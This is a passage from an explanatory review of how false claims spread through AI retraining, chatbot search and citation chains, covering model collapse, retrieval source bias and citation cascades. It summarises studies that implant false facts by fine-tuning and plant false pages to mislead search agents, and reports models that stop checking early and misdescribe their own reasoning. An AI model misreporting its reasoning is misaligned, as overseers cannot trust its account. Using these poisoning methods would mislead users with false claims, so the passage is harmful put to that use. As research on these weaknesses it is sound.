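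Shared training text is a likely cause. If several companies' models learned the footbridge's date from the same five travel pages, their agreement adds no evidence beyond those pages. None of these studies separates the effect of shared text from the effects of similar training methods or plausible wrong answers.

People may also adopt errors that models share. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested for this using 179 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all open both before and after ChatGPT's launch. The forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro had an average correlation of 0.77, though this overstates the models' dependence. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, so even unrelated forecasts have correlated errors because they share the same outcomes. Human forecasts moved towards the models' answers after the launch, but no more than their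 general movement towards the truth would explain. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. Metaculus forecasters were also far more accurate than the models, so they had less reason to defer to a chatbot than the owner of a travel site would.

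## Does retraining on AI text amplify wrong claims or erase rare ones?

If models share errors because they share training text, retraining them on text that other models wrote could make those errors more common. Most research on retraining studies a different danger, model collapse, in which rare content is lost. Collapse alone does not favour false claims over true ones. Wrong claims become more common only if some part of the retraining loop also favours whatever most of the text already states.

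### How rare content disappears

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, studied chains of models, each trained on the output of the one before. They attribute the models' collapse to errors that build up along the chain.

The main error comes from finite sampling, which can erase rare answers but almost never erases common ones. Suppose a model gives 1881 as the footbridge's date 1% of the time, and people publish 100 of its answers. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains 1881. If none does, a new model that learns about the bridge only from those answers cannot recover that date.

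Imperfect fitting adds to the damage. A model may be too simple for its data, like a single bell curve fitted to measurements that form two separate humps. The curve peaks in the gap between the humps, where there may be no data. Training may also fail to find the best fit the model could achieve. These errors can add content as well as remove it, and the next model learns the invented content along with the rest.

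Researchers call the loss of the distribution's tails early collapse. In late collapse, models converge on a narrow range of outputs that barely resembles the original text.

Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated the process with OPT-125m, a small Meta model, and a collection of Wikipedia articles. They fine-tuned the model on the articles, had it continue each 64-token passage with 64 more tokens, and trained the next model on the continuations. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Fine-tuning on the real articles reduced perplexity from 115 to 34. Later models trained only on generated text were 20 to 28 points worse, but those also trained on a random 10% of the original data in each generation were only slightly worse. Later generations produced more text to which the first model assigned a high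 probability, along with some that it would never have produced.

Part of this loss of variety came from how the researchers generated text. They used beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation and so puts less common ones at a disadvantage even before any sampling error.

### Collapse without a preference for errors

Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, proved that if simple language models are each trained only on the previous model's output, they eventually always produce the same token after a given piece of text. Each new model draws n samples of the next token from the previous model and copies their frequencies exactly. If all n samples are the same token, every later model produces only that token. This has some chance of happening from any starting point, so it is certain to happen eventually.

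Their theorem also gives the speed. If D₀ is the chance that two answers from the original model differ, the average chance after m generations is

D_m = (1 − 1/n)^m · D₀

If we treat the footbridge's date as the next token, and 60 of 100 pages give 1874 while the other 40 give 1881, two random answers differ 48% of the time at first, 43% after ten generations and 18% after a hundred. Seddik and colleagues' bounds imply that it takes at least 96 generations on average for only one date to remain. With only six pages, five of which give 1874, the average is between four and nine generations, so obscure facts collapse fastest.

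A claim's chance of taking over equals its starting share of the pages, as both papers show. Each new page copies a page chosen at random from the current ones, so the expected share of 1874 stays at 60%, even though the actual share rises and falls by chance. Every possible history ends with 1874 on all the pages or none of them, so 1874 must win in 60% of the histories for the average to stay at 60%. If 1881 had started with 60%, it would have had the same chance.

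People in an information cascade weigh evidence, which gives true claims an advantage they don't have under random copying. With documents that were 70% reliable, the footbridge writers settled on the right date 75% of the time.

Collapse can still create false confidence. At the start, someone who asked the model several times would probably get both dates and see that it was unreliable. After collapse, they would get the same date every time, whether it was right or wrong, even though the average error rate is still 60%.

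### When the loop favours the majority

Now suppose that authors ask a chatbot for the date twice and publish it only if both answers agree. If a share x of the answers is wrong, the share of wrong dates on the new pages is

x² / [x² + (1 − x)²]

This squares the odds in each generation. A wrong date that starts with 60% of the text rises to 69%, then 84%, then 96%. One that starts with 40% falls to 31%, then 16%, then 4%. This kind of sharpening removes minority errors and entrenches majority ones.

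Fresh evidence can stop a majority error from growing. Let a share h of each generation's text come from people who have consulted documents themselves and are wrong 20% of the time. Then

x(t+1) = (1 − h) · x(t)² / [x(t)² + (1 − x(t))²] + 0.2h

| Fresh human text | Long-run share of the wrong date, starting from 60% | Long-run share, starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 91% | 91% |
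| 20% | 4% | 78% |
| 50% | 11% | 11% |

A wrong date that starts at 60% becomes less common if at least about 19% of the text is fresh. Once the error has spread to nearly every page, reversing it takes about 23% fresh text. When the right date gains a majority, sharpening favours it, so the error can fall below its 20% rate in the human text. These numbers are illustrative and don't estimate how much fresh text the web needs. A guidebook whose author copied the date from a chatbot would not count as fresh text.

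Whether real models behave like the neutral case or the sharpening one depends on how people generate and reuse their text. Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, show that training on a model's own output need not sharpen it. If p(y) is the model's probability of an output y, the average push that training gives its parameters is

Σ p(y) · ∇ log p(y) = ∇ Σ p(y) = 0

where ∇ stands for the change with respect to the parameters. The probabilities always add up to 1, so their sum cannot change. Individual samples still push the model in random directions, as in neutral resampling, but there is no consistent push towards common answers.

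Sumit and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba. The model answered 3,000 trivia questions, trained on its answers and answered the questions again, for five rounds. The entropy of its answers, a measure of how uncertain it was about each token, fell by 60% between the first set of answers and the fifth. Most of the drop came from training on each answer twice, and the rest came from top-p sampling, a common setting that drops the least likely tokens. When the researchers removed both, entropy barely changed, going from 0.292 to 0.296, although they ran this version only once.

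The effect of top-p sampling also reinforces itself. In this experiment, the sampler always chose the top token if it had a probability of at least 95%, which was the case for 73% of tokens at the start and 90% after five rounds.

Both causes probably have counterparts on the web. When four travel sites copy a page that repeats a chatbot's answer of 1874, the next model trains on that answer five times. Chatbots that favour likely tokens also leave out some of their less common answers before anyone can publish them.

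### Keeping the original text

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that earlier studies had mostly discarded the old data each time they retrained. Many old pages remain on the web, and developers' training sets have been growing. Meta trained the first Llama model on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion.

Researchers trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models got worse at predicting held-out stories when each generation's stories replaced the previous ones, but did as well as before or better when the new stories were added to the old ones. The larger training set did not fully explain this difference, because performance still declined when the researchers replaced the old stories with a generated set as large as the combined one.

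A simple estimate shows why old data helps. Suppose 100 people measure the footbridge, and a model learns the average length. It then generates 100 new measurements scattered around that average, and the next model learns from those alone. Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, show that the variance of the estimate after T generations is

1/n + 1/n₁ + … + 1/n_(T−1)

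in units of the variance of one measurement, where n is the number of real measurements and n₁, n₂ and so on are the sizes of the generated sets. With 100 measurements every time, the estimate after 100 generations is only as reliable as one original measurement. Replacement can work if the generated sets grow fast enough. If they double in size every time, starting with 200, the estimate always remains as good as one from 50 original measurements.

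If the old measurements stay in the pool, the first generated set makes up half of it, the next a third and the next a quarter. The variance stays within π²/6 (about 1.64) times its original value, however many generations follow. The hundred original measurements therefore still give about as much precision as 61 would without retraining. Vu and colleagues cite work by Dey and Donoho that extends this bound well beyond simple averages.

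Keeping old data reduces random error but does not remove a consistent bias. Under the squaring rule from the footbridge example, suppose each generation adds as much AI text as there was human text at the start, and nobody deletes anything. A wrong date that starts at 60% of the pool reaches 84% after nine additions. This is slower than when new text replaced the old, where the wrong date reached 96% in three generations. But its share keeps growing because the original text becomes an ever smaller part of the pool.

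*Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) describes a related limit in statistics, for programs that rank variables by how well they predict an outcome and discard the weakest. Repeated training on generated outcomes can make these programs rank an irrelevant variable above a relevant one. More data makes the ranking more precise but cannot by itself correct the order.

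Consistent bias also helps to reconcile Gerstgrasser and colleagues' result with a more alarming one. In *Strong Model Collapse*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) prove for a type of regression that enlarging the training set can stop improving the model when as little as 1% of the data is synthetic. For example, if 1% of the bridge measurements come from a model that is always 3 metres too high, the average will be 3 centimetres too high however many measurements there are. The error in that example stops falling but need not grow from one generation to the next, so whether it counts as collapse depends on the definition.

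Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. In one experiment, an image model's error doubled over five generations and then levelled off. The team that ran it called this collapse because the error had risen. Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who reserve the word for error that keeps growing, took the same chart as evidence that accumulating data prevents collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the catastrophic predictions mostly depend on unrealistic conditions, above all the deletion of old data, but they take the loss of rare content seriously. One of the eight definitions covers models that produce content unsupported by the original data, but none covers a model that becomes more confident in a false claim while its overall accuracy stays the same.

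Theorists also disagree about how much real data is enough. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that, under standard assumptions, models can avoid collapse even as real data shrinks towards zero as a share of a growing training pool. It also constructs cases where, without those assumptions, collapse is arbitrarily fast. *How Recursive Training Collapses and What Can Be Done About It* proves that gradually reducing the share of real data always fails in the long run. The results probably differ because the first paper assumes that all the old data is kept, whereas the second assumes that real data is mixed into each generation.

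Experiments with text suggest that modest amounts of real data do much to preserve diversity. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) repeatedly fine-tuned a model with 125 million parameters. Its outputs lost diversity without new real text, but a small inflow kept them diverse and let the model keep improving. Kovač and colleagues ran chains of 20 generations on social media posts and Wikipedia paragraphs, adding new human posts each time. With one set of tweets, quality and diversity hardly changed when one sixteenth of the added posts came from models. The losses grew as the AI share rose to about half, then levelled off.

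They also found that human text from one site had little influence on what models wrote in the style of another. A large supply of careful encyclopedia articles might therefore do little to improve AI-written travel pages. In a separate experiment, the models' political bias grew, shrank or reversed after retraining, depending on the leaning of the human posts.

### What developers do with AI text

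Real training falls somewhere between replacing old data and keeping all of it. Vu and colleagues think developers mostly train on a selection of their old and new data, because using everything would be too expensive. *Collapse or Thrive* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) compares this approach with two others. Training on a selection protects original text less than full accumulation does, since a rare page can stay in the archive but not be selected.

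Developers also add AI text on purpose. Microsoft trained its Phi 1.5 model on synthetic "textbook" material, and later versions combined synthetic text with web pages. Text chosen deliberately may have different effects from chatbot answers that a web crawler happens to collect. Many developers have published little about their training data since 2023, so it is hard to know how well they filter the collected chatbot answers.

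Vu and colleagues also modelled several companies that train on one another's output. Each company's model can learn from data that only a competitor holds, because some of it shows up in the competitor's published text. This exchange also makes the models more alike. It could help a rare fact survive if one company has the newspaper that gives the date as 1881, but it could also spread one model's invented date to all the others.

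Minchev, Alexandrov and colleagues, in *Toward Evaluating Model Collapse in LLMs*, tested filtering in continual pretraining, where a developer trains an existing model further on general text. Accuracy fell steadily over repeated rounds when a high share of the text was synthetic. It fell less, but still fell, when they selected the text as a developer might.

The filter's criteria matter as much as how much it removes. *Beyond Model Collapse* argues that checking synthetic examples before training can prevent collapse, because telling good examples from bad is easier than producing good ones. This is true of a computer program that a developer can run, but a filter based only on writing quality would probably keep the polished sentence with the wrong year for the footbridge.

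Models can also filter their own output by how confident they are in it. *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* proves that this can prevent collapse, even with no real data, but such a filter also keeps the model's confident mistakes. When Sumit and colleagues kept only the more confident half of each round's answers, the model's average confidence was 4.6 percentage points too high after five rounds, compared with almost no error when they kept a random half. They tried this only once, with a simpler filter than the one in the proof, but the result is what sharpening would predict.

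The opposite approach, ignoring tokens the model already predicts with high confidence, looks more promising for calibration. *ForTIFAI* (2025) proposes training this way and reports that models could then tolerate 2.3 times as much synthetic data before collapse. In Sumit and colleagues' experiment, the method kept the model's confidence close to its accuracy.

### Accuracy and confidence over generations

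Sumit and colleagues measured a model's accuracy and confidence, which perplexity and diversity don't capture, on 600 multiple-choice questions held out of training. After five rounds of ordinary self-training, accuracy had fallen only slightly, from 57.3% to 56.7%. They had adjusted the model's confidence to match its accuracy at the start, but by the end it was 4.9 points too high. Among the fifth of answers it was most confident in, the share that were correct fell from 86.7% to 80%.

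This is the clearest evidence that retraining can increase confidence without adding knowledge, but the effect was small and was found in one small model. The researchers could largely correct the overconfidence by rescaling the model's probabilities, without knowing any of the right answers. Replacing half of the model's own answers with reference answers made it underconfident instead. The experiment measured confidence in general, so it cannot show whether a specific wrong answer in the training text became more common.

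Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs*, found a larger loss of accuracy. They repeatedly fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, on short Wikipedia passages of which 25%, 50% or 100% were synthetic. They tested it on 500 questions about history, geography, religion and general facts. With entirely synthetic text, accuracy fell within a few generations and the answers eventually became gibberish. With 25%, the model stayed accurate for longer, then began giving wrong answers in fluent sentences.

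They tracked the answers to a question about why the Spanish came to America. In the 25% chain, the fourth generation assigned a probability of 94.5% to the right answer, that they came to expand Spanish territory. The sixth assigned 93.6% to a wrong answer, that they were escaping oppression at home, and the tenth assigned that answer 98.2%. On a question about ancient India, the original model was wrong. Later models in the same chain assigned over 99% to the right answer, but subsequent ones returned to the original mistake.

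In these examples, the model probably lost the information it needed and became confident in another option, rather than picking up a wrong claim that was gaining support. The training passages were general Wikipedia text and continuations of it, and the researchers don't report that any of these passages repeated the wrong answers. Repeated training on real passages alone might have done some of the damage, but every chain included some synthetic text, so there was no comparison to test this. The examples are also inconsistent, because the 100% chain is shown with a different first answer to the question about the Spanish even though all the chains started from the same untouched model.

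Keisha and colleagues found that accuracy on religion questions fell by 0.05 points per generation when they trained on passages related to world religions, compared with 0.84 points when they trained on general passages. Like Kovač and colleagues' results, this suggests that the total amount of human text matters less than whether it covers the relevant subject.

A specific falsehood can enter a model through training. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), researchers implanted false facts, such as bad baking advice, by fine-tuning models on machine-written documents or chats that repeated them. They designed those texts to reinforce the falsehood, whereas a wrong date on five travel pages would be mixed in with everything else in a web crawl. The experiment also covers only one round of training. To test whether retraining amplifies such a claim, researchers would have to let the model write new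 pages, mix them with independent human ones and retrain it several times, measuring at each step how often it repeats the claim and with what confidence.

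## Can search and retrieval spread an error without retraining?

Retrieval can spread an error faster than retraining. A chatbot can repeat a wrong date from a web page as soon as a search engine has indexed the page, often within days. If a user then publishes the chatbot's answer, the next search may find two pages with the wrong date.

A chatbot that searches also reads only a handful of pages for each question, whereas a training set contains trillions of tokens. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) collected answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and found that answers with sources cited nine of them on average. A false page about the Tarn Mill footbridge can therefore affect an answer if it is among the top results, even if true pages outnumber it across the web. The scanned newspaper with the right date may not be in those results.

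### Answers that become the same

Druck and Smith simulated this loop. They gave a model a question together with pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited for it, and collected ten answers. They then had the model expand one or more of the answers into online articles without changing the content, added those articles to the sources and asked the question again. They ran the loop in three ways:

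- In Replace All, they swapped every source for an article based on the previous round's answers, and repeated this for 10 rounds.
- In Replace One, they swapped one source per round, for 20 rounds.
- In Search, they kept the original pages in a pool and added one article per round, for 30 rounds. A search tool picked the ten most relevant passages each time.

Most questions asked for a comparison, such as the best restaurants in San Francisco, and the rest mostly asked for advice. The researchers counted a comparison question as collapsed if all ten answers named the same things, and an advice question as collapsed if every pair of answers they checked said essentially the same thing.

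Across 1,019 questions and 1,528 runs with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, 79.6% of runs ended in collapse. In the Search version, the most realistic one, the rate was between 74% and 83%. In a control run without any of the model's own articles, the answers varied as much as before.

A single article by the model was often enough to cause collapse. In Replace One, 3% of comparison questions had collapsed at the start, and 23% had collapsed after the model's article replaced one of the five to ten sources. Replacing every source at once raised the share only to 29%.

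The models cited their own articles at a rate of 38.9%, compared with 9.4% for other AI-written pages and 7.4% for human-written ones. Quality explains only part of this gap. Among sources that GPT-5.2 gave top marks for directness, organisation and relevance, the rates were 38.2% for a model's own articles and 13.3% for the original pages. Druck and Smith suspect that models favour their own text, but they cannot tell whether this is because of its style or its content. Content is a plausible reason, because each article summarises much the same sources that the model then reads again. Treating the summary as one more source counts those pages twice, as the naive Carol did with Ann's document.

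Chance also affected the results. Nine runs of a question about the best streamers on the video site Twitch ended with different lists, much as different songs won in different Music Lab worlds. Even items that appeared in all ten initial answers dropped out 7% to 10% of the time.

These results are about lost variety and don't show that errors spread. Druck and Smith left out questions with one correct answer, because good answers to those should already agree. No new human-written pages arrived during the runs, and such pages might have slowed the collapse. Druck and Smith work for Graphite, a marketing firm that tracks chatbot answers, which gives them a commercial interest in the subject.

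### AI-written pages in search results

*Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (Yu, Kim and Kim, 2026) used questions that have right answers. The researchers, from the Korean search company Naver, took 1,000 questions from MS MARCO, a Microsoft collection of search queries, and found ten web pages for each through Google. They then added 20 AI-written articles per question, one at a time. Each article combined several of the original pages and included keywords meant to help it rank well, as a content farm's article might.

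They compared two ways of choosing the top ten results. One was BM25, a standard formula that scores pages by the words they share with the query. The other was to have a language model rank the pages.

| AI-written share of all pages | Share of top ten (BM25) | Share of top ten (model ranking) | Accuracy (BM25) | Accuracy (model ranking) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 68.2% | 68.4% |
| 33% | 43% | 45% | 69.5% | 70.2% |
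| 50% | 68% | 76% | 69.1% | 70.9% |
| 67% | 81% | 80% | 67.7% | 70.2% |

AI-written pages were overrepresented in the top results, yet the answers stayed about as accurate. One reason is that 67% of the AI-written articles supported the right answer, compared with 52% of the original pages. Blending several pages probably removed some of their individual errors. But the articles contained no new evidence. If a reader found eight that supported the same answer, all eight would be mixtures of the same ten pages.

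In a second test, the added articles contained false names and numbers. When the language model ranked the articles, it kept almost all of the false ones out of the top ten. When BM25 ranked them, false articles took up 14% to 24% of the top ten, but the answers hardly ever cited them, and accuracy fell only from 68.2% to 65.6%. Much of that fall could be chance, because accuracy also varied between 66.6% and 69.0% under the language model's ranking, which let almost no false articles through. Yu and colleagues take the fall as evidence of harm.

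Neither test was a full loop, because the chatbot's answers never went back into the pool. The first test also doesn't show that search tools favour text because AI wrote it, since the articles had been optimised for search.

Research on source bias tests that directly by comparing human passages with AI-written versions of the same content. Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, tested 13 neural retrievers on 14 datasets. A neural retriever turns queries and passages into lists of numbers and looks for close matches. The researchers gave each of the top five places a weight that falls with rank, then calculated

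Δ = human share of the weighted places − AI share

If AI text takes 55% of the weighted places and human text takes 45%, Δ is −0.1. The five retrievers trained on queries paired with passages that people had marked as relevant all favoured AI text on all 14 datasets, with Δ from −0.01 to −0.34. The other eight gave mixed results, and some strongly favoured human text.

Training appears to cause the bias. When Huang and colleagues trained three of the other retrievers on MS MARCO's relevance labels, all three shifted towards AI text. They found that passages people mark as relevant tend to be more fluent and predictable, like AI text, so a retriever can learn to treat these qualities as signs of relevance. Predictability alone explains little, since its correlation with the retrievers' scores was never stronger than −0.033. Balancing such qualities in the training examples reduced the bias,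 as did removing the related component from the retriever's numbers.

Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, also trace the bias to training. They found that a retriever trained on AI-written text strongly favours such text. Search companies that retrain their tools on today's web could therefore strengthen the bias unintentionally. Word-matching methods show no consistent preference, according to *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025).

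Source bias favours AI-written truths as much as AI-written errors. It could still help spread the footbridge error, because the travel page is polished AI text and the newspaper is an old scan. The bias may be smaller in practice. Commercial search engines use other signals, such as links between sites, and AI text is less common on well-linked sites.

### What chatbots cite in practice

Allaham and Diakopoulos asked four chatbots 712 questions from real users about politics, health and the environment. They ran an AI detector on the 19,154 cited pages that they could read, and it classed about 16% as AI-written. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT. These figures are probably too low, because the detector missed about 31% of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as AI-written.

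Druck and Smith's estimate for ChatGPT is much higher, at roughly 40%, partly because they focused on comparison questions and partly because they counted pages that their detector classed as partly AI-written.

In Allaham and Diakopoulos's audit, 97% of the AI-written sources came from outside the 25 most-cited sites. Most of the sites outside that group appeared only once or twice, which makes their quality hard to monitor. Answers to questions about obscure local facts probably depend on such sites more than most answers do.

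Neither audit checked whether the cited pages were accurate or whether the chatbot had written them. Whether a model wrote its own sources seems to matter a great deal. In Druck and Smith's simulations, about 40% of the original sources for comparison questions were already AI-written, yet few answers had collapsed before the researchers added the model's own articles.

### One false page among true ones

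In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) planted false pages to test whether models would repeat them. They built four small artificial internets with 15,476 articles about invented people and events. They then asked six OpenAI models 587 questions about them and let the models search and read practically without limit. In half of the runs, the top result of the first search was a false article written for that question.

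GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2% when a planted article supported a wrong answer, even though several independent articles supported the right one and typically no other article supported the wrong one. The models seldom searched further, and they reported high confidence in their wrong answers.

*DRNOISE* (2026) describes a similar test of research agents, which are models that run many searches before answering. None of the true documents in its 100 tasks stated the answer outright. For example, an agent had to combine certificates with delivery logs to find which supplier had both a valid safety certificate and a perfect delivery record. Two separate sets of records led to the right answer. The researchers then added one ordinary-looking report that named the wrong supplier.

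GPT-5.4's accuracy dropped from 81.7% to 15.7%, and DeepSeek V4 Flash's dropped from 88.7% to 1.0%. Agents searched less after seeing the false report, and some repeated its claim even after finding records that contradicted it. Telling them to verify claims helped but did not solve the problem.

A simple calculation in *DRNOISE* shows why stopping early does so much damage. Suppose that disproving a claim takes m further steps, that an agent gives up with probability s before each one, and that it always answers correctly once it has the disproof. It then repeats the false claim with probability

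1 − (1 − s)^m

If an agent has a 20% chance of giving up before each step of checking a claim, it will repeat 20% of the false claims that take one step to disprove and 67% of those that take five. Writers who have to pay for each archive visit likewise stop going once they are fairly sure of a date.

These results seem to conflict with those of Yu and colleagues, who added up to 20 false articles per question and saw little change.

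| Experiment | Form of the true evidence | False pages | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, BM25 | Ordinary web pages, about half of which support the right answer | Up to 20 | 68.2% | 65.6% |
| Shah and Ozgur, GPT-5 | Several articles, each with part of the answer | One, ranked first | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| *DRNOISE*, GPT-5.4 | Records that the agent must combine | One | 81.7% | 15.7% |

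Much of the difference is probably due to how easily the model could find the true answer. Yu and colleagues used real questions, which their model could often answer from a single page or from its own training. In the other two experiments, the false page gave a complete answer, while the model had to piece together the true one and had no knowledge of its own to check against. A false page is thus most dangerous when it is the only one that answers the question directly. This would apply to the footbridge if the travel site states the 1874 date clearly and the newspaper mentions the opening somewhere in a badly scanned column.

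The number of false pages also matters. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025), two common methods of answering from documents lost 46% of their accuracy as the researchers added more false documents.

### Does repetition count as evidence?

A second copy of the same page gives a careful reader no new evidence. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested whether 13 openly available models also disregard such repetition. They showed each model two tables that disagreed about an invented fact, such as a person's date of birth, and named a source for each. Most models favoured government offices and newspapers over private individuals and social media users.

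The researchers then showed the social media user's table twice, under the same user's name. Every model now favoured the repeated claim, and the average preference shifted by about 30 percentage points. When the second copy came from a different user, which would add some support, the shift was 34 points. When both users' names appeared above a single copy, the shift was only 6 points. The models therefore responded mainly to how often the text appeared and hardly at all to how many people vouched for it, which means they counted the same evidence twice.

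An instruction to ignore repetition weakened the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original preferences. Schuster and colleagues did better by training one small model to give the same answer with and without the repeated table. Together with an instruction to consider credibility, this removed up to 79% of the effect.

Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, found a similar pattern with real web pages on debated yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory. He gave four models up to ten documents that all opposed their initial answer. The models changed their answers in 63% to 68% of cases when the documents were distinct, and in 70% to 77% when they were paraphrases of a single document. For Llama 3.1 70B, distinct documents were more persuasive when there were only one or two, but paraphrases became more persuasive as the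 number grew. The models' explanations of their choices were also unreliable. Asked which document had mattered most, Llama named the right one only 26% of the time.

Extra copies of a document can determine which of two conflicting claims a model repeats, but they evidently don't make an undisputed fact much easier to find. Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026), in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, gave four small models up to five documents that all supported the right answer to a question about invented events. Neither exact copies nor paraphrases made the models significantly more accurate, but documents of different kinds, such as a news report and a blog post, improved accuracy by 17% to 47%. The study measured only accuracy, so the copies may still have made the models more confident.

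The effect of repetition also depends on what other information the model has. Naphade found that repetition had less influence when the model had already seen one document on each side. Schuster and colleagues found a strong effect despite open disagreement, but their two claims were equally plausible and came with no arguments. A bare historical date is more like those claims, so a model that finds 1874 on five travel pages and 1881 in one newspaper will probably answer 1874, even if all five pages copied one chatbot answer.

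### Order and prior knowledge

In cascade theory, early choices have more influence than later ones. The order of documents within one search has a similar but small effect. Naphade gave models one document supporting their initial answer and one against it, and Llama 3.1 70B was 3.5% more likely to keep its answer when the supporting document came first. Shah and Ozgur found a much larger harmful effect from a false article at the top of the results, but they compared it with having no false article, so its rank may not have been the main reason.

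The order in which people publish answers probably matters more. Druck and Smith shuffled the sources in every round, so no page benefited from its position, and the answers still collapsed. Which lists survived depended partly on which answers happened to become articles early. If the travel page had by chance given 1881, later searches would have reinforced the right date.

A model's own knowledge could interrupt this process if the model relied on it over a bad page. Yigit-Sert (2026) tested GPT-4o on 100 questions, many of them about common misconceptions, in *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*. The model answered 74 correctly without searching. She then gave it three passages per question and counted how many of those 74 questions it no longer answered correctly.

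| Passages | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|
| Three from Wikipedia | 37.8% |
| Two from Wikipedia, one false | 41.9% |
| One from Wikipedia, two false | 45.9% |
| Three false | 56.8% |

The false passages account for only about 19 points of the last figure, because GPT-4o also lost many answers when given Wikipedia passages. Many of those losses were probably not false beliefs. Yigit-Sert counted any reply without the correct fact as wrong, and rated how assertive each wrong reply was from 0 to 2. Wrong replies averaged 1.6 points higher after three false passages than after Wikipedia passages, so the Wikipedia average was at most 0.4. GPT-4o seems to have hedged when the Wikipedia passages didn't settle the question, and to have stated the wrong answer firmly when false passages supplied one.

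*The Facade of Truth* (2026) reports that fabricated evidence made GPT-5 rate misinformation as more credible and changed the model's advice.

A model that drops a correct answer in this way is much like Carol, who printed 1874 although her document gave 1881. If a user publishes its reply, the record gains another page with the wrong date and no sign that the model would have given the right one without searching. Larger models may drop correct answers less often. In Naphade's tests of ten models, the larger ones generally changed their probabilities less after reading documents, though this would also make them slower to accept a correction.

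Ordinary searches seem to change answers much less than these experiments do. *SafeSearch* (2025) put 1,000 yes-or-no health questions to a model with and without Google, and its answer changed on 46 of them. In most of those cases, the model became more willing to accept a risky treatment, often after reading an unreliable page such as a personal blog. Nobody had planted these pages. Health is among the best-documented subjects on the web, so the rate could be higher for questions that only a few pages answer.

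## Do false claims and invented references spread through citations?

Scholarly papers name their sources, which web pages often don't, so researchers can trace a claim from one paper to the next and see how much evidence it started with. They were doing this long before chatbots existed, and the best-known example involves only real papers.

### How a hypothesis became a fact

Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, applied the term information cascade to citations. He studied the claim that in inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, patients' muscle fibres produce beta amyloid and are damaged by it. Beta amyloid is a protein better known for building up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease. He collected every statement on the subject in English-language papers indexed by PubMed, the main database of medical research, up to October 2007. This gave him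 a network of 242 papers linked by 675 citations.

Four influential papers, all from one laboratory, reported experiments that supported the claim. Two of them probably described mostly the same data. Six other papers reported experiments that weakened or contradicted the claim. In three of these, independent laboratories examined 35 patients. They found no affected fibres in 28 and five or fewer in each of the other seven, although a typical biopsy contains thousands. Greenberg identified three distortions that helped the claim gain acceptance despite this evidence.

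*Citation bias* is the systematic neglect of papers that conflict with a claim. Of the 214 citations to these experiments, 94% went to the four supportive papers and 6% to the six critical ones. Rivalry between laboratories does not explain this, because the same laboratory produced the supportive papers and two of the critical ones. Its researchers cited other experimental papers on beta amyloid 104 times, but
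never cited one of its two critical papers.

*Amplification* is the growth of apparent support through citations to papers that contain no data on the claim, such as review articles. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations increased sevenfold, to 636, while chains of supportive citations increased 777-fold, to 220,553. If ten papers cite a review that cites four experiments, those ten citations create forty new chains to the experiments without adding any data. In Greenberg's network, 63% of all chains ran through a single review, and 95% ran through four reviews by one research group. The critical view had 21 citations and 28 chains. Nobody published a rebuttal of the critical experiments, and most authors ignored them.

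*Invention* is the creation of a fact through citation alone. One paper suggested that deposits of beta amyloid "may represent early changes" in the disease. A later paper cited it for the unqualified claim that the deposits come before other damage. Greenberg found 37 citations supporting statements about this timing, nine of them to papers that contained nothing about it. He also found three papers that cited an experiment as confirming the main claim, although it had detected no beta amyloid in three of five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two. Ten years later, 7,848 supportive chains depended on those three citations.

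Researchers also used these distortions in grant proposals. Greenberg obtained nine proposals that the US National Institutes of Health had funded and found citation bias or invention in eight.

Greenberg wrote only that the belief was "possibly" an information cascade. His caution is justified, because people in a strict cascade set aside their own evidence, and most of these authors had probably never seen the critical experiments. The reviews they relied on omitted those experiments. To test how much the omissions mattered, Greenberg simulated a network in which every paper that made the claim also cited the critical evidence then available. Five of the six critical papers then ranked among the network's most authoritative.

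Greenberg's analysis shows that published confidence in the claim grew faster than the evidence, as cascade theory predicts when people count repetitions as support. It does not show that the claim is false, because he did no experiments on the disease. The analysis also qualifies the theory's prediction that showing readers where a claim came from will reduce false confidence. These papers named their sources, but what was first written with a "may" was still later stated as fact, because later authors didn't check the original wording.

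### The Brazilian aardvark

Wikipedia asks its editors to cite published sources, but journalists and authors also use Wikipedia. If they repeat a false statement from it, an editor can then cite their work as a source for that statement.

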